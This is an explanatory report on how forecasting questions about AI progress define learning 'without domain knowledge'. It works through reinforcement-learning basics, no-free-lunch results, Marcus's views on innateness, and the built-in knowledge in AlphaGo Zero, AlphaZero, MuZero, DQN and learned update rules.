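# Hard-Coded Domain Knowledge, Reward Shaping and Learning from First Principles in AI Forecasting Questions

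## Forecasting questions about AI and the terms they use

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, with a date and written rules for deciding the answer. Researchers and funders use such questions to measure how fast artificial intelligence is advancing, and many count a result only if the system learned the skill itself. This condition is usually a short phrase, such as "no game-specific knowledge" or "un-augmented with domain knowledge". Domain knowledge is knowledge specific to one task or family of tasks. For example, a chess program contains domain knowledge if its programmers typed in a list of good openings. The boundary between domain knowledge and ordinary program design is much less clear.

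In January 2021, Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, opened the question *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021). Forecasters had to predict the best score that any machine-learning model "un-augmented with domain knowledge" would hold on 14 January 2022. In this 1980s game, the player collects keys and crosses dangerous rooms, earning few points along the way.

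Published scores on the game already differed more than tenfold, depending on how much researchers had told their systems about it, so the forecast depended on which of those scores the question's last phrase excluded. The phrase may rule out only hand-written instructions for playing, or it may also rule out a program that reads the player's position for the system or one that returns the game to a saved position during training. The middle half of the community forecast ran from about 47,000 to 379,000 points, but the range doesn't show how much of the uncertainty was about AI rather than the meaning of the phrase.

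### The parts of a question

A question has a title, resolution criteria, dates and a resolver. The title labels the question, and the resolution criteria are the rules that settle it. Metaculus' *FAQ* compares these criteria to a legal contract between the forecasters and the site. Most questions also have a background section, but Metaculus normally settles them on the criteria alone, so an author who explains "domain knowledge" only in the background has done little to define it.

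People can forecast from a question's open date to its close date, which were 14 January and 13 March 2021 for the Montezuma's Revenge question. The date that determined the answer came ten months later, and Metaculus settled the question in March 2022. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) can stay open until 2200, so its terms may have to fit systems that nobody has yet imagined.

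The resolver is the person or body that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can do this, except for a few highly important questions. For those, the site names a Resolution Council, an individual or group that decides how the question resolves.

If a question's resolution criteria fail, Metaculus can resolve it as "Ambiguous" or "Annulled", and it scores nobody in either case. It uses "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is not. The FAQ's examples of annulled questions include one on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", because researchers define the word differently and disagree about which energy inputs and outputs to count. A domain-knowledge clause can cause either problem. A company may announce a high score but keep its training method secret, which leaves the facts unclear. Even if it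 publishes everything, including its code, two resolvers may disagree about whether a saved-game feature is "knowledge".

The FAQ mainly emphasizes fairness. If two people read the criteria carefully and reach different reasonable interpretations, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. A late clarification can hurt people who forecast under the other reading, so Metaculus prefers to clarify soon after a question opens. It also wants every yes-or-no question to have a clear route to "No" as well as to "Yes". This is difficult when the criteria require a system to succeed without help, because resolving the question as "No" may require examining how researchers built every system with a high enough score.

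A 2016 survey asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games "using no game-specific knowledge". In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) tried to decide whether a new system had done this. Grace called the phrase a "somewhat ambiguous term", thought the system probably qualified, and asked for others' opinions.

Better forecasters will not remove the problem of ambiguous terms, because skill at predicting events is of limited use when the doubt is about how an administrator will interpret a word next year. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but he also complains about prediction markets and Metaculus questions with gamed resolution criteria.

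The answers also feed into later research. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, commissioned the set of AI questions that included the Montezuma's Revenge question. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 of the 111 questions as unambiguously resolved by June 2023 (some of the others had years left to run). From the resolved questions, Prieto concluded that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. If a resolver reads a clause too strictly or too loosely, a wrong answer enters calculations like this one.

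### Reinforcement learning in a five-square corridor

Many of the systems in these questions use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to obtain more reward. A small game can illustrate the vocabulary. The game has a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a key on square 1 and a locked door on square 5. The player starts on square 3 and can move only left or right. The player picks up the key by stepping onto square 1 and wins by reaching square 5 with it.

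The program that chooses the moves is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. After each move, the environment returns an observation, which in this game is the number of the player's square. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this rule as a = π(z), where a is the action, π is the policy and z is the agent's internal state. When a new observation o arrives, the agent replaces z with SU(z, a, o), where SU is a state-update function.

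In the corridor, the player on square 2 should go left before finding the key and right afterwards, but the observation is "2" both times. The agent therefore needs memory to tell the two situations apart. Its internal state z can provide this by recording whether the player has stood on square 1.

Reward is a number that the environment sends after each move. Here it is 1 for winning and 0 for anything else. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and in this case it ends with a win or after 20 moves. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so that the agent's aim is to maximise

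r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first move, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The shortest win takes six moves, two left and four right. With γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while a win in ten moves is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39. Training therefore favours quick wins, although the reward contains no rule about speed. Designers choose γ, and in a long game the choice matters a good deal: even at 0.99, a reward a thousand moves away is worth only about 0.00004.

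At the start of training, the policy is usually close to random. When an episode ends in a win, the learning algorithm makes the moves that led to it more likely, though algorithms differ in how they divide credit among the moves. Until the first win, every episode earns zero, so the rewards provide no basis for preferring one move to another. This problem arises with sparse rewards, which the agent receives rarely, often only on completing the task.

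The problem gets worse as the corridor gets longer. If episodes stop after six moves, exactly one of the 64 possible sequences wins, and a random player will soon find it. If the corridor is 21 squares long and the player again starts in the middle, the shortest win takes 30 moves, and a random player finds it about once in a billion attempts. Montezuma's Revenge is difficult for a similar reason, and a designer who knows the game can be strongly tempted to give the system a hint.

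### Performing a skill, learning it, and learning it unaided

A report that an AI "beat" a game may mean that the system can play the game well, that it learned to do so, or that it learned to do so without task-specific help. People often conflate these claims.

A hand-written chess program performs the skill, but the other two claims are false of it. One example is the chess cartridge that Atari sold for its 2600 console in the late 1970s. Programmers wrote in the rules, a procedure for looking ahead a few moves and a way of judging positions, and no amount of play changed any of this. It was still a respectable opponent. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* recalls that AIs were losing at Atari 2600 chess not long ago. In the corridor, a one-line program can win every episode without learning anything: go left until you have stood on square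 1, then go right.

Suppose instead that a designer trains a corridor agent and adds a small reward for picking up the key. The agent learns to win through its own trial and error, but the designer has given away half of the solution, so the claim that it learned without task-specific help is at best doubtful.

The titles of three Metaculus questions about Montezuma's Revenge differ in how they treat learning and domain knowledge. *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017) uses the word "competency", which, taken alone, a hand-written script could satisfy. *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (Metaculus, 2021) is about learning, and sets a 30-minute limit for it. Only the title of the highest-score question includes the clause about domain knowledge.

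The claims also need different evidence. A score or a recording is enough to show performance, but to show learning, one has to know how the program was made. To show that nobody helped, one has to know everything the developers did, including things they may not have thought worth writing down. In the Portal run in OODA Loop's headline, an enthusiast had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, play through the whole puzzle game on its own, in 3,336 tool calls. The run clearly shows performance. But Portal came out in 2007, the web is full of walkthroughs, and OpenAI trains its models on large amounts of web text, so a completed game cannot show how much of the solution the model worked out during play.

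### Where help can enter

Help can come from seven places, all of them possible even in the corridor example. The designer can build it into the program's structure, by reserving a piece of memory for "has the key"; into the inputs, by displaying the distance to the key; into the actions, by offering a single "fetch the key" command in place of separate steps; or into the reward, by adding a bonus for getting the key. Help can also come from training data that includes recordings of people winning, or from the simulator, the copy of the game used in training, if episodes can restart with the key already in hand. Finally, it can come from the surrounding software, or harness, which for a language model might include a written note that keys open doors.

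The rules of one prize show how an organiser might try to close these routes. In *10k challenge can ai finish a game*, vjeux offers $10,000 for an AI that beats Gambonanza, a turn-based game inspired by chess, "without any prior knowledge". The AI may only read pixels and send mouse inputs, and may not access the game's memory. Entrants can prepare programs and prompts beforehand as long as these contain no "game-specific logic". If the game's rules and strategies end up in the models' training data, vjeux reserves the right to switch to a similar game. Entrants must also submit the whole conversation, a trace of the winning run, the code, and the initial prompts and programs.

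This is more careful than most forecasting questions, but it doesn't define "game-specific logic". The AI may search the web for how to build a chess optimizer, while strategies for Gambonanza's own mechanics are off limits. Gambonanza is inspired by chess, so a chess optimizer looks a lot like domain knowledge. The rule works because vjeux wrote down the example and will personally judge the entries. Someone given only the term might well have decided that searching for a chess optimizer was off limits too.

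Harnesses are also hard to classify, because much of what they do isn't specific to any game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with a harness that keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With this harness, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. Neither feature gives the model information about a puzzle, but either could plausibly affect its performance.

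A question on the prediction market Manifold, *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*, instead limits the programmers' time. They get "days, not months" to connect the AI to a game, and the AI must then play as well as an amateur who is equally new to it, without any practice. A time limit is much easier to check than the contents of a program, but a competent engineer can still write a lot of game-specific code in three days.

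## Why no learning system starts from nothing

A strict enough reading of a clause against domain knowledge would rule out built-in knowledge of any kind. A system with no built-in knowledge could not learn anything, as an example with three levers proves.

### The no-free-lunch result

Imagine a wall with three levers, A, B and C. Each lever either opens a door (1) or does nothing (0), so there are 2³ = 8 ways to wire the wall. A learner pulls A and B, watches what happens, and must predict C. Suppose that A opens a door and B does nothing. Only two of the eight wirings fit these results:

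| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiring 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A learner that predicts 0 for C is right about wiring 1 and wrong about wiring 2, and predicting 1 reverses this. Any other results from A and B would also leave two wirings that disagree about C. Every fixed way of predicting C, even always predicting the opposite of what B did, is therefore right for exactly four of the eight wirings, the same average accuracy as a coin toss.

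Wolpert and Schaffer proved the general form in the 1990s, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Averaged over all problems with yes-or-no labels, every learner correctly labels 50% of the examples it hasn't seen.

Letting the learner keep collecting data doesn't help. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history.

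To do better than 50%, a learner has to favour one wiring over the other before it pulls C. Suppose that, when A and B give 1 and 0, wiring 1 is the true one with probability p, and the learner bets on wiring 1 with probability q. Its chance of being right is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If p is 1/2, this sum equals 1/2 whatever the learner does. If p is 0.9, a learner that always bets on wiring 1 is right 90% of the time, and one that always bets on wiring 2 is right 10% of the time. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the general version, where performance depends on a similar sum of products with a term for every possible function. The number q represents the learner's prior, which is its preference among possibilities that fit the data equally well. The learner can't get this preference from pulling A and B again, because both wirings predict the same results.

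Sterkenburg and Grünwald raise a serious objection to the averaging. If every wiring is equally likely, then however many levers a learner has pulled, the next one is still fifty-fifty. Averaging this way assumes a world in which nobody can learn anything, so naturally all learners do equally badly there. They argue that it was up to Wolpert to justify the equal weights, which Wolpert never did. They therefore reject the popular conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent.

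They still accept a weaker claim that doesn't require averaging. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another such algorithm does well. In the lever example, a learner that predicts 0 fails on wiring 2, where a learner that predicts 1 succeeds. So every learner that works from data alone has a prior that suits it to some situations and not others.

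This rules out learning "from scratch" in the strictest sense. Even the corridor agent from the previous section had a prior, because repeating the moves that had led to a win relied on the key and the door being in the same places next time.

### A prior need not be about the task

The lever example shows that the learner must prefer some wirings to others, but that preference could be as general as "expect simple patterns". *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues for such a universal bias. The theorems therefore don't imply that a successful algorithm needs knowledge of its particular domain, though people have often drawn that conclusion. If they were right, no successful algorithm could satisfy a clause against domain knowledge.

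Goldblum and colleagues make the case with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A very short program can produce a million alternating 0s and 1s, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. At most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. An average over all possible labelings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Real data sets, by contrast, compress well, and a learner that prefers simple explanations has an advantage on all of them at once.

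The group also tested whether real neural networks have this preference. They rearranged tables of data about advertising clicks and airline delays into images, then trained networks designed for computer vision on them. Although such data have no spatial structure for a vision network to exploit, the networks compressed the correct labels well enough to guarantee much of their accuracy on new examples. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, favoured simple number sequences, and so did untrained language models with random settings.

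So a vision network contains a prior, and much of it isn't about vision. Specific knowledge is still useful, because a preference for simplicity doesn't include the fact that keys open doors, and an agent that starts with this fact may need far fewer episodes.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish a learning algorithm from the model it is given. Many standard algorithms take both data and a model, meaning a set of candidate explanations that somebody chose in advance. The algorithm can be entirely generic while the model contains all the assumptions about the task. A developer who reports using "a general-purpose learning algorithm" therefore has not said whether the system had domain knowledge.

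### Four quantities, and what "innate" means

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the ingredients of any mind or machine with a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In the corridor example, a includes the procedure that makes rewarded moves more likely, and r includes the numbering of the squares and any memory reserved for whether the agent has the key. A hand-coded rule that doors need keys would be part of k, and the episodes the agent plays are e.

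For Marcus, a true blank slate would have *r* and *k* equal to zero and *a* equal to some tiny value, such as a bare procedure for adjusting the system after rewards. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem to show that *a* can't be zero and a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues to show that *r* can't be zero either, which leaves only *k* as a candidate for removal.

The formula is useful as a checklist. People who say that a system "started from nothing" usually have k in mind, and the formula is a reminder to ask about a and r as well. It can't be used for calculation, because its quantities have no units and the boundaries between them are vague. Marcus, for example, counts the same search procedure partly under a and partly under r.

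Marcus notes that Mameli and Bateson (2006) found more than two dozen uses of "innate", including "universal" and "biological", and he adopts the sense "acquired independently of learning". In this sense, anything programmers put into a machine before training is innate. That covers much more than domain knowledge. Marcus says that a, r and k may each be domain-specific or general. The number of layers in a neural network is innate, and so is the size of the steps by which training adjusts it. A question that excluded everything innate would exclude every system ever built, so a usable clause has to specify a narrower part of what the designers supplied.

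Marcus argues that evolution is not an alternative to prior knowledge, because it builds machinery that already contains such knowledge. One well-known way to deny that anything is innate is to call evolution a kind of learning, so that a newborn animal's abilities come from its ancestors' experience. Marcus calls this one of the weakest replies in the debate. It stretches "learning" to cover what both sides believe, and if all change over time counted as learning, the word would also cover the formation of rocks.

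Marcus is surely right in the case of forecasting questions. AI's counterpart to evolution is decades of research in which people tried designs and kept the ones that worked. That research shouldn't count as the system's own learning, because by that standard even a hand-written chess program would have taught itself to play.

Marcus wants AI researchers to build more innate machinery into their systems. In a debate at New York University in October 2017, he proposed ten candidates, including representations of objects and of cause and effect. The neural-network researcher Yann LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate. Two weeks later, DeepMind announced a result that seemed to strongly support LeCun.

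### What AlphaGo Zero was given

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It had first trained on the moves of human experts. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, and called it a significant step towards a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input". The scientific paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues has a bolder title, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, and describes the program as starting "tabula rasa", Latin for a blank slate.

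AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes in a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search to play out possible continuations on an internal board. It explores more often the moves to which the network gives a high probability and those that have turned out well so far in the search. After 1,600 of these simulations, it has better move probabilities than the network gave it. The program plays whole games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to those from the search and its estimate comes closer to the actual winner, which makes the next search stronger.

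The network began with random settings and played random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had the same design but also used human games and hand-made features.

Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by nearly the same method. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi program Elmo 90–8, with two draws.

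Both papers list the domain knowledge in the program, which most announcements don't do. The AlphaGo Zero list was meant to include everything the team would have to replace for the program to learn a different game of the same type.

| Item | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Used in the search to simulate moves and score finished games; the program also gets the legal moves | Same uses in the search; the rules also determine how the inputs and outputs encode castling, promotion and so on |
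| Shape of the board | Input is a 19 × 19 image | Inputs and outputs are grids that match the board |
| Symmetries | Rotated and reflected positions in training and search; the board appears from the side of the player to move | Rotations and reflections dropped |
| Scoring | Tromp-Taylor rules, which also work for unfinished positions | Same for overlong Go games |
| Length limit | 722 moves | Set from the typical length of a game; overlong chess and shogi games count as draws |
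| Exploration | Not on the list | Typical number of legal moves sets the amount of random noise |

The input for chess is a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares. Some show where each type of piece stands, in the current position and the last few, and others record castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, with separate grids for queen-like moves, knight moves and unusual promotions, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves instead of the output grids. Training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical, so the chess knowledge built into those grids seems to have mattered little.

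The lists are candid, but AlphaGo Zero's is incomplete. The team added random noise, with a parameter of 0.03, to make the program try unusual moves. AlphaZero uses 0.03 for Go, 0.15 for shogi and 0.3 for chess, so the parameter depends on the game and, by DeepMind's own standard, probably belonged on AlphaGo Zero's list. The team had also tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings on games of Go. AlphaZero still receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, which AlphaGo Zero's list counted as use of a symmetry but AlphaZero's list leaves out. These omissions are small, but they suggest that even developers who try to list everything will sometimes miss items.

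AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections, yet it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, a result that *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, calls interesting. But AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, more than four times as many as the version it beat. Rotating and reflecting a position turns one training example into eight, so AlphaZero may have made up for the missing knowledge with more experience, trading k for e in Marcus's terms.

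### Marcus's objections and DeepMind's narrower claim

Marcus replied to DeepMind that AlphaGo Zero is not a blank slate, because a, r and k are all nonzero. The most important example is the tree search, which DeepMind's programmers wrote and which self-play could not have produced or removed. The next is convolution, which makes a neural network look for the same small patterns everywhere on the board, so it doesn't have to relearn a corner pattern that turns up two points to the left. Marcus writes that it would be astonishing if DeepMind could do as well, in comparable training time, without convolution or something similar.

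Marcus also objects to the sampling of rotated and reflected boards. DeepMind used it for Go but not for chess, where a rotated position makes no sense, and that choice relied on people's knowledge of the two games. Finally, ten of the seventeen authors had worked on the earlier AlphaGo paper, and one, Fan Hui, had been European Go champion several times.

Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games, from 2015, which received the screen, the score and the possible joystick actions, but no rules, symmetry tricks or tree search. The Atari system was much closer to a blank slate, and Marcus infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the structure the Atari system lacked. He also suspects that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go, failed, and not reported it, but offers no evidence for this.

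These objections are convincing against the phrase "tabula rasa" and the paper's title, but they are much weaker against the paper's narrower claim that the program had "no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules".

Convolution came from image recognition. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that it suits Go, whose rules are local and the same all over the board, better than it suits chess and shogi. In chess, for example, a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The same kind of network still reached superhuman strength in chess and shogi. Tree search is harder to classify, because researchers first developed the Monte Carlo version for Go and the designers knew that looking ahead helps in Go. But it contains no information about which moves are good, and the AlphaGo Zero paper cites similar methods in robotics and industrial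 control. The symmetries follow from the rules, and DeepMind had disclosed them.

The objection about expert authors is hard to assess. The team's expertise matters only if some of it reached the program, and little knowledge of good play seems to have done so. All earlier Go programs avoided filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because this is nearly always a blunder. AlphaGo Zero could make such moves and had to learn for itself that they were bad. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and later came to favour new variations. Only late in training did it learn to handle "ladders", long chains of captures that beginners are taught in their first lessons. A program built with human teaching would probably have learned them earlier.

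Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network beat it within the first day of training.

Stockfish's developers at the time had supplied it with knowledge of how to play chess well, including point values for the pieces, tables of good squares, measures of king safety and pawn structure, a book of openings, and a database of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces. AlphaZero had none of this built in, only the rules of chess.

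The narrower claim is therefore close to the truth, unlike the title. But the "basic rules" gave AlphaGo Zero more than the phrase suggests. A person who has read the rules of Go can imagine a few moves ahead, with mistakes. AlphaGo Zero's search had the rules built in as a perfect simulator, which it could use in each of the 1,600 simulations it ran before every move.

### What MuZero removed and what it kept

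Two years later, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) described MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches without a simulator, using a substitute for the rules that it learns itself. One network turns the program's observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third estimates the best moves and the eventual outcome. The search runs entirely on hidden states.

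DeepMind did not specify what these hidden states should represent. During training, it had the program predict five steps ahead in games the program had played, and adjusted all three networks together to make the predictions of reward, outcome and search result more accurate. A hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board position.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, rule out illegal moves, and recognise when a game is over. MuZero's search doesn't use the rules for any of this. It can consider illegal moves or continue past checkmate, but it learns in training that such lines gain nothing.

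DeepMind kept much else, including the tree search, a convolutional network of the same general type and the board-shaped inputs. It also kept the elaborate encoding of chess moves, which has separate grids for a piece's starting square, its destination and any promotion. For chess, the team extended the input from the last 8 positions to the last 100 so that the program could predict draws correctly, a change that required knowing the rules about draws. MuZero also receives the list of legal moves for the actual position on the board, though not for the hypothetical positions in its search. The real game still enforces the rules whenever the program plays.

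The abstract's phrase "without any knowledge of the game rules" is too strong, because the program plans without the rules but its inputs and outputs still reflect them.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and did slightly better in Go with a smaller network. The same algorithm also played 57 Atari games and beat the previous best system on 42 of them. Its median Atari score was about 20 times that of human testers, with random play counted as zero. Marcus had predicted that a system for both board games and Atari would probably need more innate machinery than either had used alone. He was half right, because MuZero has more innate algorithms (a) than AlphaZero, including those for learning a model of the game, but less innate knowledge (k). DeepMind also chose how many simulations it ran per move, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari.

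One of the 57 games was Montezuma's Revenge, which the Metaculus question asked about. MuZero, the best general planner of its day, scored 0 points on it in the standard test, against an average of 4,753 for the human testers. This is probably because the game's rewards are sparse, so the search has no reward to guide it until the program has found some points.

### Learning rules that a machine discovers

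In all these programs, people wrote the learning algorithm, the part that turns experience into better play. Researchers have since begun to automate this too. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), a program discovered an entire update rule in toy environments, and agents using the rule then made some progress on Atari games. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) searched through possible learning objectives and rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a classic method that corrects each prediction of future reward using the next one.

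Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got a much stronger result with DiscoRL, a system they published in *Nature*. They ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment, that all learned by the same rule. The rule was a neural network, called the meta-network, which began with random settings, so the agents' updates were random at first. The researchers then measured the agents' performance, calculated how a change to the meta-network would have improved it, and made the change. After many rounds, the meta-network had become an effective learning rule that new agents could use in new environments.

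The agents also made predictions whose meaning nobody had fixed in advance. By the end, some of these tracked useful things, such as whether a large reward was coming soon.

The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it outperformed human-designed rules on these games, with an average score of 13.86 after excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results. It also worked on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of environments that were not used to discover it. The researchers then added these two collections to the discovery process, obtained another rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on games that had not been used to discover either one, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

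This removes one source of built-in knowledge, the equation that people used to write, along with any assumptions they deliberately put in it. But people still chose the environments, the rewards in them, the design of the meta-network and the measure of success. The choice of environments matters a good deal. Oh and colleagues found that the learned rule improved as they increased the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises earlier studies in which the design of the environments, and symmetries that researchers built into the learned rule, affected how well such rules carried over to new tasks.

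In the corridor, a designer could discover a learning rule by training thousands of agents in thousands of different corridors, all with keys and locked doors. The rule might well strengthen any behaviour involving a key. A new agent with this rule would start with a random policy and no hints, yet master the five squares in a few episodes. The designer would have supplied the knowledge that keys matter by choosing training tasks in which they always do, without coding it explicitly. If the tasks had also included mazes, card games and driving, the rule would have been less specific to keys, and it would be fairer to call it general.

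The same reasoning applies to Disco57's score on Atari. Each agent starts untrained, but the designers selected its learning rule for success on those games, including Montezuma's Revenge. The tests on NetHack and Sokoban are better evidence of learning without task-specific help.

Marcus's answer about evolution fits this case closely. The search for a rule builds machinery that contains prior knowledge. That knowledge is innate for the agent that receives the rule, but learned for the project as a whole. Both descriptions are correct, and a clause requiring a system to have "learned the game itself" doesn't specify whether the system is the agent alone or the agent together with the search that produced its rule.

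Evidence will also be harder to find. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2025) compares discovery methods on several properties, including interpretability, which is important for a resolver. Anyone with the training can read a hand-written equation and see whether it has a term for keys. A meta-network is a large collection of numbers, so the resolver would have to ask instead which environments the developers used to discover it.

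## Five tests for telling domain knowledge from general design

Resolving a question with a domain-knowledge clause requires separating the task knowledge that designers supplied from their general design choices. Researchers usually discuss this as "inductive bias", meaning any assumption that designers build into a learner, but *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan* (2021) describes the notion as often vague. The literature suggests at least five tests for telling task knowledge from general design. The names below are this report's own, not standard terms.

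| Test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Replacement | An item is domain knowledge if developers must replace it before the system can learn a different task. |
| Same settings | An item is general if developers use it unchanged across many tasks, and domain knowledge if they don't. |
| Source | An item is domain knowledge if someone put it in because of what they knew about this task. |
| Removal | The further performance falls without an item, the more it counts as domain knowledge. |
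| Length | The more information an item carries about the solution, the more it counts as domain knowledge. |

The removal and length tests give amounts rather than a yes or no, so a forecasting question that used either would need a threshold.

### What DeepMind gave its Atari agent

The Atari system that Marcus contrasted with AlphaGo Zero, DQN ("deep Q-network"), estimates how much future reward each joystick action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) describes an early version that played seven games. According to the paper, it was given no "game-specific information or hand-designed visual features" and learned from the video, the rewards, the end-of-game signal and the list of possible actions.

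However, DeepMind's program processed the Atari images before passing them to the network. It converted each frame from 128 colours to grey, then shrank and cropped it from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84. It then stacked the last four frames because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

The program also repeated each action for several frames, usually four, so that the agent could play roughly four times as many games with the same computation. During training, it clipped rewards by changing every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. Reward clipping puts games with very different scores on a similar scale, but it also removes the difference between small and large rewards of the same sign.

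*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes two more aids in the better-known 2015 version. That version merged neighbouring frames, because the Atari hardware draws some objects only on every other frame. It also ended a training episode whenever the player lost a life, even if lives remained, which gave the agent a strong incentive to avoid dying because it got no further reward after a death.

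Much of this set-up is still in use. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) uses the same grey squares and stack of four frames, with clipped rewards in training.

This table shows the results of four of the tests on six hard cases: convolution and board symmetries from the Go programs, three of DQN's aids, and a discount factor that a developer tunes on one game and keeps for all the others. "Yes" means the item counts as domain knowledge when the other tasks are games of the same broad kind.

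| Item | Replacement | Same settings | Source | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | No | No | Mostly no | Probably yes |
| Board symmetries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Loss-of-life signal | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reward clipping | No | No | Unclear | Depends |
| Action repeat, as in 2013 | Yes | Yes | In one game | Yes |
| Discount factor tuned on one game | No | No | No | Depends |

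No row has the same clear answer all the way across.

### Replacing an item, or keeping it everywhere

DeepMind used the replacement test to list the domain knowledge in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The test works well for board symmetries, because DeepMind had to remove them for chess.

Other cases depend on which "different task" is meant. Convolution carries over from Go to chess or from one Atari game to another. But in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) had to drop it when they moved Atari agents to simulated physical control tasks, where the inputs are lists of numbers with no spatial layout. Convolution is therefore general among games with a screen or a board but domain knowledge in a wider set of tasks, so a question that uses this test has to specify the set.

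The test also misses hints that a system can ignore. Suppose a designer gives the corridor agent an extra input that is always 1, the number of the key's square. This input is clearly domain knowledge about the first corridor. In a new corridor with the key on square 4, the input is wrong, but the agent can learn to ignore it, so nobody has to replace anything.

Mnih and colleagues used the same-settings test when they cited DQN's identical settings across seven games as evidence that it used no game-specific information. The one exception was Space Invaders, where they repeated each action for three frames instead of four because the lasers blink and were invisible at four. The 2015 version replaced this fix with one for the whole console, merging frames so that the lasers were visible, and repeated actions for four frames in every game.

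Small exceptions like this are easy to overlook. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same settings for six games, except for a small constant in the training algorithm that differs for Pong. Its software also takes an action automatically in games such as Breakout, which stay frozen until the player presses the fire button, so it includes a tiny piece of knowledge about how to play them.

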